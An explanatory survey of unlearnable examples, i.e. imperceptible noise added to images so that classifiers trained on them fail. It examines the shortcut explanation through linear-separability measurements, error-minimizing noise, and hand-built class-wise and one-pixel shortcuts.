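# Shortcut learning in unlearnable examples: why models learn the added noise and not the content of the images

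## What unlearnable examples are and what the shortcut explanation claims

Unlearnable examples are training data, mostly images, with small, nearly invisible noise added. A neural network trained on them scores well during training but fails on images without the noise. The leading explanation is that the label (the name of the class, such as "ship" or "frog") is easier to predict from the noise than from the image's content, so the network learns the noise as a shortcut.

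Researchers developed the technique to protect data. People post photographs and artwork online, and companies collect them to train models without asking. One firm gathered more than three billion face images this way, a case that *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites as a motive. A selfie with added noise still works as a profile picture but is of little use for training. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) dates the field from *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), although *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) had pursued nearly the same goal two years earlier. Papers also call unlearnable examples "availability attacks" or "poisons", which is confusing because the person who adds the noise is usually trying to protect the data. "Protected data" is a more neutral name.

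### The owner, the trainer and the noise budget

An owner adds noise to each image in a labelled set and publishes the result. A trainer downloads the published images without permission and trains a classifier on them. Huang and colleagues assume that the owner cannot change the images after publication, influence the training, or access any other data the trainer has collected. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), the trainer has the noisy images but neither the clean originals nor the noise by itself. The trainer also picks the network and the training procedure, as *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains, so the owner needs noise that works against networks the owner has never seen.

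The noise in unlearnable examples acts during training and worsens the model's performance on ordinary images. Li and colleagues distinguish unlearnable examples from three techniques that are easily confused with them. An adversarial example is a test image altered to fool a model that has already been trained. A backdoor also enters through the training data, but the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a trained model.

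Researchers limit the size of the noise, because the owner's task would be easy if images could be changed at will. A digital colour image stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, and the usual limit lets the noise move each number up or down by at most 8. Papers rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1 and write the limit as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the noise and the norm is the size of its largest entry. Huang and colleagues took this limit from research on adversarial examples, which treats changes of that size as imperceptible. For ImageNet photographs, which have a higher resolution, they allowed 16/255. Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Each change is tiny, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the owner may set the noise for each one separately.

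The limit on how much pixels may change can determine whether a method works. Liu and colleagues re-tested a method that applies a different random filter to each class of images. In its original form, the method changes pixel values by about 22/255 on average, and a network trained on the filtered images classified only 24.74% of clean test images correctly. When they clipped the change to 8/255, accuracy rose to 87.45%, close to the 91.45% of a network trained on clean data.

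That figure, the clean test accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that the trained network classifies correctly. It is the standard measure of success, and the owner wants it low. Liu and colleagues find that earlier papers differ on how low it should be. Some aim for chance level, which is 10% for ten equally common classes, and others aim for the lowest accuracy they can get. Liu and colleagues prefer chance level, with good reason. A network that consistently took every cat for a dog and every dog for a cat would score zero on both, even though it had learned to tell them apart.

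### The two-level objective

The owner's problem has a compact mathematical form. Write $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its label and $\delta_i$ for its noise. Write $f_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. The owner looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta^*(\delta)}(x),\,y)\big]$$

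$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)\quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le 8/255 .$$

In the first line, the owner picks the noise that makes the trained weights do as badly as possible on clean images. In the second, the trainer finds those weights by fitting the noisy images as well as possible. Feng and colleagues formulated a version of this problem in 2019, and Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, describe it as the problem that all methods in the field try to solve.

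Nobody solves this problem exactly for deep networks. To score one candidate noise, the owner would have to train a network to completion, and to improve the noise, work out how the finished weights depend on every noisy pixel. Feng and colleagues approximated a solution with a second network that generates the noise. They recorded a classifier's path through training on noisy images, then replayed it, adjusting the generator at each point so that the classifier's next update would raise its loss on clean images. After 500 rounds, the noise cut a small network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images from 77.28% to 28.77%.

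The objective rewards a high loss on clean images. It has no term for shortcuts, and in principle noise could produce that loss in many ways. The claim that successful noise works as a shortcut is therefore a hypothesis about the solutions researchers have found, and it needs its own evidence.

Class-wise noise adds one shared pattern to every image of a class, so the published image is $x_i+\delta_{y_i}$ and CIFAR-10 needs ten patterns. Sample-wise noise gives each image its own pattern, $x_i+\delta_i$, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images need 50,000 patterns. Class-wise noise takes less computation to make, and an owner can add it to new images of the same class without computing anything more, but it is also easier to remove. Yu and colleagues point out that a trainer who has related images could remove a shared pattern from all of them once a single one has leaked.

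Class-wise noise fits the shortcut explanation easily because each pattern appears with only one label, so the noise predicts the label by construction. It is far from obvious that sample-wise noise also predicts the label, since the noise on any two images need not have anything in common.

### Making error-minimizing noise

Huang and colleagues replaced the two-level objective with an easier one. Their error-minimizing noise lowers the training loss:

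$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i).$$

The weights and the noise now pull in the same direction. For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10 the recipe runs as follows.

1. The owner takes a surrogate network, which stands in for the trainer's unknown one. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers.
2. The surrogate trains on the noisy images for ten update steps while the noise stays fixed.
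3. The owner freezes the surrogate and changes the noise. For each image, the owner computes how the loss depends on every pixel value, moves each value by 0.8/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. This happens 20 times per image.
4. The owner checks how often the surrogate misclassifies the noisy images. If the error rate is below 1%, the noise is ready. Otherwise the procedure returns to step 2.

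In symbols, one move in step 3 is

$$x'_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t-\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'_t),y))\big),$$

where $x'_t$ is the noisy image after $t$ moves, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the cut back to the budget. Researchers make adversarial examples with the same formula, except that they put a plus where this one has a minus. For class-wise noise, the owner makes one move per image and lets the moves pile up in a single pattern for the class. A fifth of the training images is enough for that, and the procedure stops at an error rate of 10%.

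Step 2 uses few training steps because Huang and colleagues found that they had to limit the surrogate's training to get effective noise. Both halves of the recipe lower the same loss. The limit is probably needed because a surrogate trained freely would lower that loss by learning the images' content, leaving little for the noise to reduce.

The owner never measures the loss on clean images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Priors Backfire* that this method and some related ones are called two-level optimization but in practice just alternate between two minimizations. The procedure therefore doesn't guarantee low accuracy on clean test images, although experiments have found that result.

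Huang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached a clean test accuracy of 94.77%. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise on every training image it reached 19.93%, and with class-wise noise 16.42%. The noise also worked on networks other than the surrogate, with accuracy falling to 18.89% for a ResNet-50 and 29.00% for a VGG-11. Recent reruns gave slightly higher accuracies. Liu and colleagues measured 24.82%, and Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, measured 24.17%. Zhu and colleagues also tried random noise, which left accuracy at 94.11%, compared with 94.45% for clean data, so the drop is not simply the result of adding noise to the images.

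An accuracy of 20% is still twice the chance level, so the network has probably learned something about the content of the images. These numbers are also for a training set made up entirely of protected images. When Huang and colleagues left a fifth of the training set clean, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% for training on the clean fifth alone. The protected images added little to what the network could learn from the clean ones, but they did not interfere with it.

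To make error-maximizing noise, the owner instead takes a surrogate model that has finished training and chooses noise that raises its loss on the true label or lowers its loss on a chosen wrong label. The owner then publishes the image with its true label. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that these images are also useless for training a classifier of natural images, apparently because the noise contains features of the wrong class.

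### "Nothing to learn"

Huang and colleagues attributed their recipe's success to how networks learn. A network changes its weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so if the loss on an image is already close to zero, the weights hardly move and the network learns almost nothing from it.

Taken literally, the explanation that there is "nothing to learn" from the images is incomplete. The loss is near zero for the surrogate, whose weights have adapted to the noise over many rounds, but the trainer starts with fresh random weights. For ten classes, a network that guesses at random has a loss of about 2.3, whether or not the images carry noise. The trainer's network then reaches a high training accuracy, so it must learn something that this explanation leaves out.

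Huang and colleagues argued that with class-wise noise, the network learns the correlation between the pattern and the label and neglects the real content. They saw no such correlation in sample-wise noise, so they used the argument about low loss there, which left them with two mechanisms for what looks like one effect. Yu and colleagues then examined several kinds of sample-wise noise and reported that a linear classifier can separate these by label too. That made a single explanation possible for both kinds of noise, and they took its name from existing work on shortcut learning.

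### Natural shortcuts and added ones

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. In its best-known example, a network may seem to recognize cows very well but fail on a photograph of one on a beach. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so the network could label them correctly by detecting the grass.

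"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" places shortcuts between overfitting and the intended rule. An overfitted rule fits the training images but fails on new images of the same sort. A shortcut works on new images of the same sort but fails on images that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule, such as recognizing an object by its shape, works on both. In the paper's example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but it fell to random guessing when the objects appeared in other positions, because it had learned their location and ignored their shape.

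The definition applies to protected data with one adjustment, which Yu and colleagues make in a footnote. They treat the clean test set as the shifted one, because every training image carries noise and no clean test image does. A network that relied on class-wise noise would do well on new images with the same noise and fail on clean ones, just as the star-and-moon network failed when the shapes moved. By this taxonomy it has learned a shortcut, even though the early papers often say that it "overfits" to the noise. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the rule a network learns, while papers on protected data mostly use it for the cue, in this case the noise.

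The added noise differs from grass in important ways. Grass is in plain view, fills its own part of the picture, and is a shortcut only because of where cows live. Most cows that the network meets later will also stand on grass, so nobody notices the problem for a while. The owner adds the noise to the training images on purpose. It is too faint to see, lies on the same pixels as the content, and is absent from every image in the clean test. When Yu and colleagues proposed the explanation, they wrote that there was no direct evidence that deep networks would take a shortcut like this. The idea had some support, since Geirhos and colleagues had already listed high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the eye among the cues that networks pick up from natural images. Still, networks might well have learned the strong content instead of the faint cue mixed into it.

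The artificial shortcut has a big advantage for researchers because they have the noise as a separate file. They can show it to a network without the picture or move it from one picture to another, which nobody can do exactly with a natural shortcut such as the grass under a cow.

### Three claims in one explanation

Recent papers state the shortcut explanation almost as a matter of course. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), models favor the noise over the content because learning the noise reduces the training loss faster. Li, Xu and colleagues write that networks memorize associations between noise and label instead of learning what the images show. Statements like these combine three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

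One claim of the shortcut explanation, about the data, is that the noise predicts the label. Researchers can check this on the noise alone, before training a network on the protected images. The claim can hold even if the relationship between noise and label is less simple than Yu and colleagues found. Zhu and colleagues call the linear version of the explanation incomplete, partly because some effective noise is no easier for a linear classifier to sort than clean images are.

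Another claim is that the trained network relies on the noise to classify images. This doesn't follow from the claim about the data, because an image can contain a useful cue that a network never uses. Li, Xu and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise. It reached 61.82% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 84.10% when they continued its training on clean images instead. The noise reduced accuracy, but a network that classified images by the noise alone could not get near 62% on images without it.

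The boldest claim is that the network fails to learn the content because it relies on the noise. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) states this most strongly, saying that a network trained on such data "will learn nothing but the perturbations". This claim matters most to an owner who worries about privacy, but low clean test accuracy cannot establish it. A network might base its answers on the noise and still compute useful information about the content in its inner layers, even when its final answers are wrong. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported in 2023 that this happens with several kinds of noise, contrary to what they described as a widespread belief that such networks learn only shortcuts. The causal part of the claim also needs evidence, since a network could rely on the noise and be poor at the content without the first causing the second.

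## Measurements of the noise itself

To check whether the noise predicts the label, researchers subtract each clean image from its protected version, which leaves only the noise. Yu and colleagues gave each piece of noise the label of the image it came from, then measured how well a very simple classifier could sort the pieces by class.

### Fitting a linear classifier to the noise

The classifier was linear. For each class it multiplies every input value by a weight, adds up the results and picks the class with the highest total:

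$$\hat{y}(\delta)=\arg\max_{k}\,(w_k\cdot\delta+b_k)$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise written as a list of 3,072 numbers, $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant, so ten classes need 30,720 weights. The classifier has no hidden layers, so it cannot recognize a pattern, such as a shape, that appears in different places. The data are linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every item correctly. Yu and colleagues rescaled every piece of noise to the same length so that the classifier could not use the noise's overall strength. They reported training accuracy, which is the share of pieces classified correctly among those used to fit the weights.

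The classifier reached 49.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. It reached 100% on error-minimizing noise, on noise from the generator that Feng and colleagues built in 2019, and on noise from neural tangent generalization attacks (NTGA), which compute it from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. Its accuracy on error-maximizing noise was 100% when the noise pushed the surrogate towards a chosen wrong label, and 91.5% when the noise only raised the loss on the right one. A network with one hidden layer of 30 units correctly classified at least 99.9% of every kind of noise, compared with 70.1% of clean images.

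The methods for generating the noise have little in common, and one of them raises the loss that another lowers. Yu and colleagues suspected that the different kinds of noise shared a property after plotting them with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data onto a plane and tries to keep similar items close together. The noise formed a cluster for each class, while clean images of different classes were mixed together. These maps are weaker evidence than the fits because, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out, linearly separable data can look mixed on a t-SNE map.

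Yu and colleagues tested whether the noise is linearly separable because the surrogate networks used ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, so noise computed from it might be easy for a linear classifier to separate. They replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, and computed new noise. The linear classifier again reached 100% on error-minimizing noise and on error-maximizing noise with a chosen wrong label, and 92.7% on the untargeted version. ReLU is therefore not the cause, but the test doesn't show what is. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that separable noise is an easy solution for the optimization to find, and they leave the reason to future work.

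### When a perfect score says little

With class-wise noise, a perfect score follows from the way the owner makes the noise. Call CIFAR-10's ten patterns $p_1$ to $p_{10}$ and take the patterns themselves as weights, with $w_k=p_k$ and $b_k=-\tfrac12\|p_k\|^2$. The total for class $k$ on pattern $p_j$ is then

$$p_k\cdot p_j-\tfrac12\|p_k\|^2=\tfrac12\|p_j\|^2-\tfrac12\|p_j-p_k\|^2 ,$$

which is highest when $k=j$, because only then is the distance in the last term zero. This classifier simply picks the nearest pattern, and it makes no mistakes as long as no two patterns are identical. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues accordingly call class-wise noise trivially separable. Even random class-wise patterns scored 100% in their test.

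Sample-wise noise has no such guarantee, so a high score is informative, but only if there are enough images. Suppose there are $N$ images with $d$ values each. Fitting the labels exactly means solving $N$ equations for each class, with $d+1$ unknowns (the weights and the constant). If $N$ is no larger than $d+1$, a solution exists for any labels, barring coincidences such as duplicate images, so even randomly shuffled labels can give a score of 100%. For two classes, Cover's theorem shows that a linear classifier can still fit at least half of all possible labellings with up to two images per unknown.

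CIFAR-10 is well past that point, with 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, or about 16 images per dimension. The classifier scores roughly 50% on clean images, which confirms that it cannot fit every dataset. Its 100% score on sample-wise noise therefore reflects a property of the noise.

Perfect linear separability would mean much less on the ImageNet subset that many of these papers use. Zhu and colleagues describe their version as 130,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image. Because there are more values per image than images, a linear classifier could in principle also sort the clean photographs perfectly, or even random noise drawn separately for each image with no relation to the label. Small collections have the same problem, since a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 3,000 images of CIFAR-10's size.

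*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) reports that a linear classifier fitted 31.71% of clean images from CIFAR-100 and 49.38% of those from Tiny ImageNet. It fitted more of Tiny ImageNet even though that set has 200 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. Part of the reason is probably that Tiny ImageNet's images have four times as many values, which gives the classifier far more weights to adjust and makes even arbitrary labels easier to fit. In high dimensions, a better test would fit the classifier to part of the noise and score it on the rest, because a classifier that had only fitted arbitrary labels would do no better than chance on noise it had not seen.

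### Noise that a linear classifier cannot sort

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test with more kinds of noise. They trained the linear classifier for 500 steps, where Yu and colleagues had used 50, which may be why their accuracy on clean images is a little higher, at 53.88%. The classifier reached 100% on almost every kind of noise. The exception was autoregressive noise, in which a fixed formula computes the change to each pixel from the changes to its neighbours. The classifier reached 39.58% on this noise, which is lower than its accuracy on clean images.

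Autoregressive noise nevertheless protects data well. A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise classified 13.77% of clean test images correctly, compared with 24.56% for sample-wise error-minimizing noise in the same paper. Noise therefore need not be linearly separable to work, but aiming for separability is still a useful way to make it. In 2026, Liu and colleagues computed noise using only a linear classifier as the surrogate, and it cut a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 12.77%.

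A convolutional network, which slides filters across the image, still needs only two layers to classify autoregressive noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore proposed a looser condition, that effective noise is "simple", with linear separability as one kind of simplicity.

The looser condition fits all the noise they tested, but it is harder to disprove. It allows any small network rather than only a linear classifier, so if one network cannot sort the noise, another still might. The condition also needs a limit on size, because a large enough network can sort clean images too. When Zhu, Yu and Gao used simple networks to detect protected data, a two-layer network worked, but a three-layer network fitted clean images so well that they could no longer tell clean and protected data apart.

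### Fitting the noisy images

A trainer has only the noisy images, so it matters whether these are separable as well. This is a harder test, because the content varies far more than the noise and gets in the classifier's way. Zhu, Yu and Gao proved a theorem about it for one kind of noise. Take $N$ images in $C$ classes, each with $d$ values between 0 and 1. For each class $k$, the owner makes a pattern $v_k$ by flipping a fair coin for every value and writing down $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The flips are independent, and every image of the class gets the same pattern. The noisy images are then linearly separable with probability at least

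$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right).$$

The proof again uses the patterns as weights. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the total for class $k$ is

$$v_k\cdot(x+v_y)=v_k\cdot x+v_k\cdot v_y .$$

For the right class, the last term is exactly $d\epsilon^2$, since each of the $d$ values contributes $\epsilon^2$. For a wrong class, it is a sum of $d$ terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. The terms of $v_k\cdot x$, the interference from the content, also have random signs. Both sums typically grow with the square root of $d$, while the signal grows with $d$, so the signal is larger than both if the image has enough pixels.

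The proof uses two limits. If the interference from the content stays below $d\epsilon^2/3$ in size and the overlap between different patterns stays below $d\epsilon^2/4$, the right class scores more than $\tfrac{8}{12}d\epsilon^2$ and every wrong class scores less than $\tfrac{7}{12}d\epsilon^2$. The exponentials in the theorem bound the chance of breaking either limit, and the factor $NC$ comes from summing that chance over all images and classes.

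At CIFAR-10's size, the guarantee is uninformative. With $\epsilon=8/255$, the formula subtracts about 845,000 from 1, so the lower bound it gives on the probability is negative. For the same number of images and classes, the bound rises above zero only when each image has about 253,000 values, the size of a colour picture of roughly 290 by 290 pixels.

The theorem is more useful for large collections of big photographs. The full ImageNet set has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. That is far more images than dimensions, so the dimension count alone doesn't guarantee that the noisy images are separable. For images of 224 by 224 pixels and a noise limit of 16/255, the theorem gives a probability below 1 in 10,000 that they are not separable.

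The bound also guarantees much less than experiments show. When Zhu, Yu and Gao added such patterns to CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and used them as a classifier's weights, it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. A companion theorem for patterns made of uniform blocks gives an even weaker guarantee, yet a linear classifier fitted 99.87% of images whose patterns had just 16 blocks. Neither theorem covers sample-wise noise, where separability was the surprising result, so the evidence there comes from measurements.

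Zhu, Yu and Gao also measured how separability depends on the noise limit. Their linear classifier fitted 46.53% of CIFAR-10 without noise. With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, it fitted 76.63% at a limit of 1/255, 93.15% at 2/255 and 99.87% at 4/255, half the usual limit. To make robust error-minimizing noise, the owner uses a surrogate trained on adversarial examples, so that the noise also works against people who train on such examples. With this noise, the classifier fitted only 78.49% of the images even at 8/255, although a network trained on them scored just 25.30% on clean test images.

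### Why two sets of papers disagree

Reports on error-maximizing noise appear to conflict. Yu and colleagues found that a linear classifier correctly classifies 91.5% to 100% of it, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found 100%. In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, reported that this noise and autoregressive noise have "poor linear separability close to that of clean data".

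In their appendix, a linear classifier correctly classified 86.53% of the error-maximizing noise alone but only 56.96% of the images with that noise added, compared with 47.99% of clean images. "Poor" therefore describes the result for the noisy images, not for the noise, which resolves most of the conflict. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, also fitted a linear classifier to the noisy images. Two papers from 2023 had already done this, although Hapuarachchi and Xiong write that earlier studies had tested only the noise.

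The table shows training accuracy in percent for linear classifiers on CIFAR-10. The column for clean images gives each paper's baseline.

| Paper | Fitted to | Clean images | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing | NTGA | Robust error-minimizing | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Noise alone | 49.9 | 100 | 91.5 to 100 | 100 | – | – |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Noise alone | 53.88 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39.58 |
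| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | Noise alone | 47.99 | 99.32 | 86.53 | 99.94 | 92.97 | 42.09 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Noisy images | 53.94 | 100 | 62.40 | 31.48 | 77.21 | 53.97 |
| Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) | Noisy images | 46.53 | 99.99 | 82.48 | – | 78.49 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | Noisy images | 47.99 | 99.37 | 56.96 | 95.02 | 81.46 | 48.13 |
| Hapuarachchi and Xiong | Noisy images | 48.04 | 99.98 | 76.12 | 99.79 | 77.82 | 48.75 |

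For error-maximizing noise, the lowest figure for the noise alone is higher than the highest figure for the noisy images. The figures within each group probably vary because the versions of the noise differed and the teams ran the fit for different lengths of time. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suspect that error-maximizing and robust noise vary more from image to image, so a linear classifier has less of a common pattern to find beneath the content.

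One disagreement remains, about NTGA noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could fit only 31.48% of images with this noise, well below their figure for clean images, while the two papers from 2026 report 95.02% and 99.79%. The later figures are more believable because two teams got them independently, and because the 2023 paper itself describes a method that uses a linear classifier to find and remove noise. That method worked well on NTGA images, which is hard to explain if the classifier could not find the noise.

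A slightly larger network can often fit the data when a linear classifier cannot. On CIFAR-100, Zhu, Yu and Gao fitted 37.41% of images with error-maximizing noise using a linear classifier, not much more than the 31.71% for clean images. A two-layer network fitted 83.34% of the noisy images and 26.52% of the clean ones. These results support the looser condition that the noise be simple for some small network, and they come from tests on the images a trainer would have.

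### From a possible cue to a cue in use

Separability is a poor guide to how well noise protects images. Zhu and colleagues ranked nine kinds of noise by how separable they were and by how much they reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.03 for the noise alone and 0.28 for the noisy images, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Error-maximizing noise was less separable than error-minimizing noise, yet it left the network with 11.21% clean test accuracy, less than half of what error-minimizing noise left. However, seven of the nine kinds scored above 90% on separability for the noise alone and all nine protected well, so there was little variation to correlate. The comparison shows that more separable noise doesn't reliably protect better, but separability could still help most of these methods work.

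The fits also leave out the random cropping and flipping usually applied to images during training. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that these changes easily break the linear separability of protected images, though a two-layer network could still fit them.

Even perfect separability shows only that a model could classify the training images by their noise, not that a trained network does.

Researchers use linear classifiers to show how easy the noise is to learn, but the noise harmed this kind of model least. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on images with error-minimizing noise, and it classified 32.09% of clean test images correctly, compared with 39.13% after training on clean images. Its accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, while a ResNet-18's fell by 70. Random crops and flips may have made some of the noise harder for the linear classifier to learn.

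## Shortcuts built by hand

The noise that an owner computes with a surrogate network is easy to sort by class, but it also depends on the surrogate's weights and on the images, so it could harm training in a way unrelated to shortcuts. Researchers can check this by building noise from a simple rule that ties it to the label, without a deep network. If a network trained on images with such noise also fails on clean images, an easy cue is enough to cause the failure. Yu and colleagues ran this test because separability might have been common in effective noise but not enough to make noise effective.

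### Random noise

In the simplest version, the owner draws random values within the limit, either separately for each image or once per class. The two kinds of noise look alike and are equally strong on any single image. The only difference is that the class-wise noise predicts the label.

*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on images with sample-wise random noise still classifies about 90% of clean test images correctly, but with class-wise random noise its accuracy falls to about 10%, which is chance level. Random noise of this strength therefore does harm only when it carries information about the label.

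However, class-wise random noise is an unreliable shortcut. Huang and colleagues found that it took effect mainly after the fifteenth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set), so a trainer could avoid it by stopping then. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then tested it on more networks. They set its strength, measured by its $L_2$ length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), to 1. Random values spread evenly between −8/255 and 8/255 have almost exactly the same length, so the two experiments used noise of similar strength.

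With this noise, a ResNet-18 scored 18.45% on clean test images and a DenseNet scored 9.96%. But a VGG-19 scored 81.98% and an EfficientNet 86.89%, which means they learned most of the content. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 reached 73.90%, compared with 75.30% after training on clean images. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues halved the noise on CIFAR-10, the noise had no effect. The ResNet-18's accuracy also depended on the optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Over nine combinations of the two, it averaged 33.39%, with a standard deviation of 31.24 points.

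The noise predicts the label perfectly in all of these cases, so networks do not always learn a cue even when it is perfectly predictive. This is probably partly because the noise is so fine-grained. Neighbouring values are unrelated, so when random cropping shifts an image by one pixel, the new pattern has almost nothing in common with the original at any given position. Noise made of 16 blocks of uniform colour changes much less when it shifts, and all seven networks in the same comparison reached only 12.97% to 25.49% accuracy when trained with it.

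### Points around the corners of a hypercube

Yu and colleagues wanted noise that differed from image to image but that a linear classifier could still sort. They began with a hypercube, which is a cube with any number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, their published algorithm uses 25 dimensions, so the cube has about 33.5 million corners. Each class gets a corner of its own, picked at random. To make the noise for an image of class $k$, the algorithm computes

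$$z_i=g_iA_k+c_k ,$$

where $g_i$ is a list of 25 random numbers from a normal distribution, $A_k$ is a random matrix that gives the class's cloud of points its own shape, and $c_k$ is the class's corner. If the cube is large compared with the clouds, a flat boundary can separate any two classes.

The algorithm then turns the 25 numbers into a picture by copying each one into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, arranging the patches in a 5-by-5 grid and cropping the result to 32 by 32 pixels. It scales the noise so that the typical change (the root mean square) is 6/255, which limits the overall strength but not each separate value.

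The procedure uses neither a surrogate network nor the images. Yu and colleagues generated the noise for CIFAR-10 in under 3 seconds on one processor core, while error-minimizing noise took about 3,500 seconds on a graphics card. A ResNet-18 trained on the protected images classified 13.54% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.69% after training on clean data. The noise also worked on other networks, though less well on a VGG-11, which still reached 28.3% accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%.

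A variation gives better evidence that the network learns the noise instead of the content. Yu and colleagues added noise to the training images of one CIFAR-10 class and left the other nine classes clean. On clean test images, the trained network correctly classified 94.7% of those from the nine clean classes but only 2.7% of those from the protected class. It had to learn the nine clean classes from their content, so it was able to learn from content but seems to have relied on the noise for the protected class. Its score on that class is well below chance, probably because it had come to treat the absence of noise as a sign that an image belonged to another class.

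Yu and colleagues did the same with a face-recognition dataset, protecting 50 of its 10,575 people. Accuracy fell to 13.6% for those 50 people but stayed above 80% for everyone else.

Their own follow-up experiment shows that linear separability is not sufficient for protection, although they concluded that it is. They left out the patches and drew a separate number for every value in the image, so the noise had as many dimensions as the image. They otherwise generated the points and trained the same way, with random crops and flips. Test accuracy stayed high on all three datasets they tried.

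Yu and colleagues suggest that the patches help because they make neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in natural images. The effect of cropping is consistent with this. If a crop shifts an image sideways by two pixels, three quarters of the pixels in each 8-pixel row of a patch keep their old value, whereas almost none do in noise without patches. A linear classifier that has learned weights for fixed positions fits the original noise perfectly but may therefore fail on the shifted copies that the network sees in training. The experiment supports the claim that separable noise is enough if it remains recognizable after the random changes made during training.

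### A single pixel

The patches cover the whole image, whereas *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changes only one pixel. Every image in a class gets the same new colour at the same position, and the other 1,023 pixels stay as they were.

The owner picks the position and colour by search. Each of the three colour channels may be set only to its lowest or highest value, which gives eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. With 32 by 32 positions, there are 8,192 options per class. For position $p$ and colour $\xi$, the search measures how far each image of the class would change,

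$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\lvert x_j(p)-\xi_j\rvert ,$$

where $x_j(p)$ is the original value of colour channel $j$ at that position, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then scores the option by the mean of $D$ over the class divided by its variance, and keeps the highest score.

Suppose the pixel in one corner is bright in nearly every image of a class. Painting it black might give an average change of 2.7, out of a possible 3, with a variance of 0.05, for a score of 54. A pixel near the centre, where the object varies, might give an average of 1.5 with a variance of 0.5, for a score of 3. The search ranks the corner higher because black would be unusual there in almost every image. The score does not compare classes, so the method relies on the 8,192 options to keep them distinct. Eight colours are too few to distinguish ten classes, so for at least two classes the network must also use the pixel's position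 or surroundings.

Wu and colleagues altered the whole dataset in about 30 seconds. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images scored 15.56% on the clean test set, down from 94.01%. In a family of networks with 0.37 million to 145.84 million weights, accuracy ranged from 14.74% to 21.75%, with no clear trend as size increased. Two small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, both scored about 18%.

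The one-pixel method can change a pixel from black to white, which breaks the usual limit of 8/255 per value. Even then, the total change is about as large as the usual limit allows across the whole picture. A black-to-white change in one pixel has an $L_2$ length of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, and noise that uses the full 8/255 at every value has a length of 1.74.

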